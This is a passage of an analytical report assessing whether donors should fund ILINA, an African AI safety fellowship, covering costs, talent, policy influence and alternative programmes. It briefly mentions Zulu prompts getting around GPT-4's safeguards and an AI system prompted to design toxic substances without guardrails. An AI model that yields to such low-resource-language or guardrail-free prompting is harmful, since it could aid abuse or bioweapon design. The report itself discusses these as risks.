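Excluding fellows who would have found similar jobs anyway can greatly increase the cost per placement. Suppose ten fellows cost $106,000 in total and four later get jobs in AI safety, which is $26,500 per placement. If two of the four would have found similar jobs without ILINA, the cost per additional placement is $53,000.

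Two programmes can also claim the same success. Both ILINA and AI Futures could list Dounia as an alumnus, although neither can take full credit for his career. And if a later fellowship has a fixed number of places, an ILINA alumnus who wins one may displace another good candidate. The field then gains only the difference between what the two people would contribute, which could still be considerable if the alumnus knows African law or languages that the other candidate does not.

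The $12,000 stipend would make the biggest difference if good candidates now turn ILINA down because they can't afford to take part. If the same people would accept $5,000, the extra money would make their lives easier but do less to bring new researchers into the field. ILINA could help donors judge this by reporting how many people decline its offers or leave early, and why.

ILINA could measure the fellowship's effect by tracking both its fellows and the applicants it nearly accepted. If the two groups started with similar qualifications but many more of the fellows were working in AI safety two years later, the fellowship would probably be part of the reason. With perhaps six to 11 fellows a year, one or two unusual careers could change the result, so the comparison would need data from several cohorts.

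## Testing the case for funding AI safety training in Africa

ILINA's funders have published very little about why they supported it. Open Philanthropy described its grant in two sentences, saying that it was for a fellowship on effective altruism and longtermism and that it was part of its work on global catastrophic risk. It did not mention AI or explain why it chose Anglophone Africa. SFF published the amounts it gave but not its reasons for individual grants. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, SFF also helped pay for the fellowship that AI Safety South Africa ran in Cape Town. SFF's evaluators may have wanted to build up the field in Africa, or may simply have liked both applications.

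On Manifund, the only reason the reviewer gave for supporting ILINA was enthusiasm for more diverse fieldbuilding (bringing new people and institutions into a field). Tzu Kit Chan cited confidence in Abungu and expected Abungu's projects to do more good than harm. Neither compared ILINA with other uses of the money.

A donor therefore needs evidence from sources other than the funders. The case depends on whether existing programmes overlook good African candidates, whether African governments can influence how the world handles AI, and whether people who know local conditions notice risks that others miss.

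### Whether existing fellowships miss African talent

There are more able applicants than places. AI Safety South Africa told donors on Manifund that over 1,000 people had applied to its fellowship, including Africans with papers at leading machine learning conferences. It accepted about one in 100. But applications came from around the world, and a programme that selective turns away good people from every region. The figures don't show that Africans did worse than equally good applicants from elsewhere.

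The bigger loss may be people who never apply. *The AI Safety Conversation Is Missing 1.4 Billion People*, a post by an organiser in Ibadan, Nigeria, describes courses on AI safety for researchers and policymakers. Most participants had never heard of the idea of catastrophic risk from AI and asked why nobody had told them about it. The organiser wrote that there was almost no funding for this work and that the people doing it in Africa "can be counted on two hands". When a reader pointed to ILINA and others, the organiser agreed that the field was more active than it looked and said the problem was visibility.

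Some ILINA alumni went on to the GovAI fellowship, so a leading British programme accepts Africans. This weakens the case for funding training in Africa, but the alumni may have needed ILINA's training to get in, which would strengthen it. Nobody has published acceptance rates that would show whether they did.

Employers may also value African expertise less than expertise in other regions. Abungu and colleagues noted in their 2023 paper that Open Philanthropy, when hiring for AI governance jobs that year, preferred specialists in American, European, British and Chinese policy. A very able graduate who knew Kenyan law well could still be a poor fit for such jobs. Training would help that graduate only if it also covered one of the preferred regions, or if employers came to want African expertise.

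### Visas and cost

AI Safety South Africa presented Cape Town as a cheaper alternative to British and American hubs and as an option for researchers who face strict visa rules. ILINA's 2026 fellows can avoid the visa problem because the programme is mostly remote.

Cost is less of a barrier than it first seems, at least for people who win a place. The ERA:AI fellowship in Cambridge pays a salary equivalent to £34,125 a year, or about £656 a week, and covers accommodation, travel and meals during working hours. Mansoura University in Egypt published these terms in a notice, *The Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship (Winter 2026)*, so at least some African students hear about the programme.

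The effect of visas is harder to judge, because there don't seem to be any published figures on how many Africans lose places at ERA:AI or GovAI for lack of one. GovAI expects its next winter fellows to be in London from 18 January to 9 April 2027. ERA:AI offers help with visas, but the British government can still refuse an application.

Some foreign programmes also accept people who stay in their home countries. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the American think tank whose stipend is three times ILINA's, is remote-first and can legally support fellows in many countries, according to a call that Opportunities for Youth (2026) reposted. Its fellowship is full-time, whereas an ILINA fellow can keep a job or finish a degree. *Black in AI Safety and Ethics (BASE) Fellowship* (Ogar, 2025) lists a closer competitor, a remote, part-time programme for Black researchers that was due to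 run for 12 weeks from April 2026.

ILINA's advantage therefore comes more from offering Africans a long, part-time introduction to AI safety with a mentor than from avoiding the need for visas. If it spends more on travel to conferences, as it proposed on Manifund, some fellows will need visas.

### How much influence African governments have

Training African policy researchers makes less sense if their governments can't affect the outcome. Africa has 18 per cent of the world's people but less than 1 per cent of its data centre capacity, according to *From Divide to Delivery*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Companies outside Africa build nearly all of the most advanced AI models.

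Adan's *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* explains why rich countries might prefer to negotiate among themselves. A small group can agree faster, and most of the risk comes from the few countries that host leading AI companies. Other countries may also adopt the rules later, as more than 130 did with a global minimum tax that began in OECD and G20 talks.

Adan, who has also worked with ILINA, still favoured inclusion, arguing that as AI gets cheaper and spreads, an agreement among the countries that lead in AI today won't be enough for long. If even one country lets someone publish software that helps design biological weapons, every other country is at risk. Excluded countries may also refuse to join later. Adan blamed exclusion for the apparent failure of two earlier agreements, one on investment and one on counterfeit goods. Encode Justice (2025), an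 advocacy group, added that companies could exploit gaps between countries' rules.

These are good reasons to include many countries, but they don't show that any African government has much power now. In their 2023 paper, Abungu and colleagues tried to identify specific sources of influence, including the Kenyan workforce that labels training data. A contractor for OpenAI reportedly paid Kenyan workers about $13 to $16 a day, and the authors suggested that higher minimum wages or taxes would make dangerous AI more expensive to build.

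They conceded that leading companies might easily afford the extra cost and that AI feedback could replace much of the human work. A tax could also send the work to another country, leaving Kenyans without jobs. To overcome governments' reluctance, they proposed using aid and loan conditions, so the plan would depend on donors and lenders influencing African governments as much as on those governments' own influence.

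The argument about data centres is weaker for Africa than for India. Abungu and colleagues cited an Amazon site in South Africa with a 10-megawatt solar farm, whose capacity matched one estimate of the minimum needed to train top models in 2023. Amazon and Microsoft had each announced plans for more than 1,000 megawatts in India.

History offers some support for influence through diplomacy. For example, developing countries secured decisions by consensus at the UN's trade and development conference. The paper also cites South Africa's influence on nuclear disarmament, but South Africa had built nuclear weapons and then given them up, so its case is a poor guide to the influence of countries that have never built a frontier model.

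In their 2024 paper, Abungu and colleagues accepted that national rules might achieve little, partly because people could use a virtual private network to get around a block on foreign AI services. They also knew of no regulator in the Global South that had investigated the use of AI. They recommended that governments appoint expert study groups and form coalitions to put pressure on companies and Western states. These recommendations are the best reply to the objection about influence, because African governments may matter if they act together, and they need specialists to do so.

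Some forums are already open to them. Segun and colleagues wrote that Kenya belonged to the international network of AI safety institutes, although it had no institute of its own. Three months earlier, Wiaterek and colleagues had described Africa as excluded from the network, which overstates the problem if Kenya was already taking part. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Global Majority AI Fellowship* offered to support civil society experts from the Global South at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which it listed for Geneva in July 2026. Attending such a meeting lets a country try to persuade others, but it doesn't guarantee results.

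Kenya is a sensible place to try funding AI safety training. Segun and colleagues used an index covering 41 African countries, which recorded work on AI safety, accuracy and reliability in only 11. Kenya was the only country with all three of a government framework, government action and activity by other organisations. The data end in November 2023, so other countries may have caught up. ILINA still has to get its research to officials, and there is little evidence yet that it has changed a policy.

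### What local researchers notice

Local knowledge is most clearly useful for finding failures that depend on language or local institutions, such as when Zulu prompts got around GPT-4's safeguards. Segun and colleagues warned that credit-scoring software could exclude people whose income comes from informal work, and that fraudsters in Ghana were using deepfakes to impersonate relatives in mobile money scams. The organiser in Ibadan, who builds language tools in Yoruba, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin, wrote that models trained on Western data often misunderstand how West Africans express mental distress.

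A funder concerned with extinction might reply that these are ordinary harms. The organiser answered that catastrophe could also come through a gradual loss of human oversight, which is more likely where regulators are weak and governments already use AI for surveillance. This is plausible, but neither the post nor the white paper estimates how much it adds to the risk of a global catastrophe.

Language and law also vary across the continent. A fellow from Nairobi may notice an AI model's failure in Swahili but has no advantage over someone from London in finding one in Hausa. The argument therefore supports recruiting from many countries and giving fellows projects that use what they know. It is much weaker for a project on a subject like American liability law.

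### Whether trained people leave

Successful fellows may take jobs in London or California. Britain, Canada, France and Australia are changing their immigration rules to attract AI specialists, and countries in the Global South have to compete to keep their own, according to the Wilson Center's *The Rise of AI in the Global South*. Several researchers with ties to ILINA have gone to British or American universities, and the program advertised its 2024 round by citing alumni's places on foreign fellowships.

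Whether this is a loss depends on the donor's aim. A donor trying to reduce extinction risk may be pleased if an alumnus joins a research institute in London, but one who wants Kenyan ministries to have their own advisers has lost a candidate. Segun and colleagues thought the pattern already did some harm, writing that governments neglect African needs in AI safety because diaspora experts, universities and civil society do much of the work.

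People who move can still work on African questions. Abungu coordinates ILINA while studying at Cambridge, and Adan argued on GovAI's website for including the Global South. Study abroad may also be temporary. ILINA could test the objection by reporting where its alumni live two years after finishing the program and whether their work still concerns Africa.

### Whose priorities

Funders concerned with extinction could also draw African researchers away from problems that matter more to Africans. A white paper by Segun, Abungu and colleagues shows how much the two sets of priorities might differ. They treat AI safety as a response to significant threats to people and the environment, and follow the *International AI Safety Report*'s main categories of malicious use, malfunction and systemic risk.

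Their examples are very different from those in ILINA's 2025 research call. Even the white paper's discussion of "loss of control" is about drones, mercenaries and armed groups that might seize AI weapons. It does not cover AI systems escaping human control.

| Topic | White paper | ILINA 2025 | ILINA 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that escapes human control | Not discussed as an African risk | Central, as part of existential risk | Not named |
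| Biological attacks | Not discussed | Yes | Yes |
| Surveillance and manipulation | Yes | Not named | Yes |
| Bias against African users | Yes | Not named | Not named |
| Job losses | Yes | Not named | Not named |
| Water use and electronic waste | Yes | Not named | Not named |

The table compares only named topics, and fellows could propose others. In 2025, ILINA Program also accepted ideas from a longer collection of governance questions, and its 2026 areas are broad enough to cover some topics that aren't named.

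Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* reports on a webinar about the white paper. Scott Timcke, a Research ICT Africa researcher who co-wrote the white paper, said that "AI safety without justice is just safety for some." He thought testing models and adding safeguards would not be enough, and he wanted an African safety institute, more openness about how people make decisions on AI, and attention to jobs and dependence on foreign companies.

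But not all the speakers put catastrophic risk second. Darlington Akogo of minoHealth AI described prompting an AI system, Moremi Bio, to design toxic substances without safety guardrails. He warned that someone could already use such technology to create agents nobody was prepared for. This risk is similar to the biological risk in ILINA's 2025 call.

ILINA's approach in 2025 was still open to the criticism. It asked how to make governments more concerned about existential risk, which assumes that they should be. Under Timcke's approach, ILINA would start with the harms Africans face and ask what institutions they need. For 2026, ILINA moved some way towards this by inviting projects that collect evidence on AI's effects in African countries and turn it into policy advice. The advice still has to serve "AI safety objectives", and none of the seven areas is about jobs or the environment.

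There is no evidence that funders dictated these choices. SFF's grant was for general support, so ILINA could have spent it on a broader agenda. But funders can influence such choices without giving instructions, because an organisation that needs their money has a reason to choose subjects they like.

Concern about extinction is also not foreign to Africa. Abungu and colleagues argued in their 2024 paper that human extinction would conflict with the value that many ethnic communities in the Global South place on care for future generations. A donor can reasonably accept this and still worry that work on existential risk will occupy too many of the very few researchers available.

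Other fellowships have agendas too. Research ICT Africa's *RIA Announces 2026 Africa Just AI Conference Fellows* (2026) describes a three-month programme in which four researchers who have, or are studying for, a PhD at a university in Southern Africa help develop the organisation's "Just AI" framework. That framework starts from African concerns about justice, but the host chose it, and the fellows are further into their careers than ILINA's.

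### Other ways to spend the money

AI Safety South Africa is the closest alternative for a donor who wants more technical research. Besides the $117,000 from Open Philanthropy, it told donors that it had received $134,000 from the UK AI Security Institute for research on how to evaluate AI systems. Its Cape Town fellows worked together in person, with research managers and mentors from institutions such as Google DeepMind and MIT. ILINA's fellows also have mentors, but its remote programme offers less daily contact.

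It also reaches more beginners. Two of its introductory courses had over 100 participants each. It reported helping at least ten people decide to move into AI safety careers, including one who became a software engineer at the training organisation BlueDot Impact. These are its own figures, but they are more specific than ILINA's statements about alumni.

Donors could also see from AI Safety South Africa's appeal what extra money would buy. The program had room for up to nine more fellows and stated the cost of each. ILINA's appeal gave the stipend per fellow but not the number of places. However, ILINA reserves its fellowship for Africans and does much more work on law and policy. AI Safety South Africa planned to coordinate its work on African AI risk with ILINA, so the two may be more useful together than as rivals.

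The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security is more like a university department. The University of Cape Town and the Global Center on AI Governance launched it in November 2025, according to AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025). Canada's International Development Research Centre and the British foreign ministry fund it.

The hub plans to run honours courses in AI safety, workshops on testing models for dangerous behaviour, and a course in AI diplomacy for African policymakers. It lists research opportunities for 15 honours students, four master's students and one PhD student. It also offers researchers computing power and plans to let communities report harm from AI, with particular attention to women and girls who face deepfakes and disinformation. ILINA has no comparable degree, course for officials or public reporting system.

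For a donor who mainly wants governments to be ready for AI, the hub's training for officials is a more direct route than a fellowship for graduates. But many of the hub's programmes were still only plans, so it has even less of a record than ILINA. It also already has public funders, so a private gift may make less difference.
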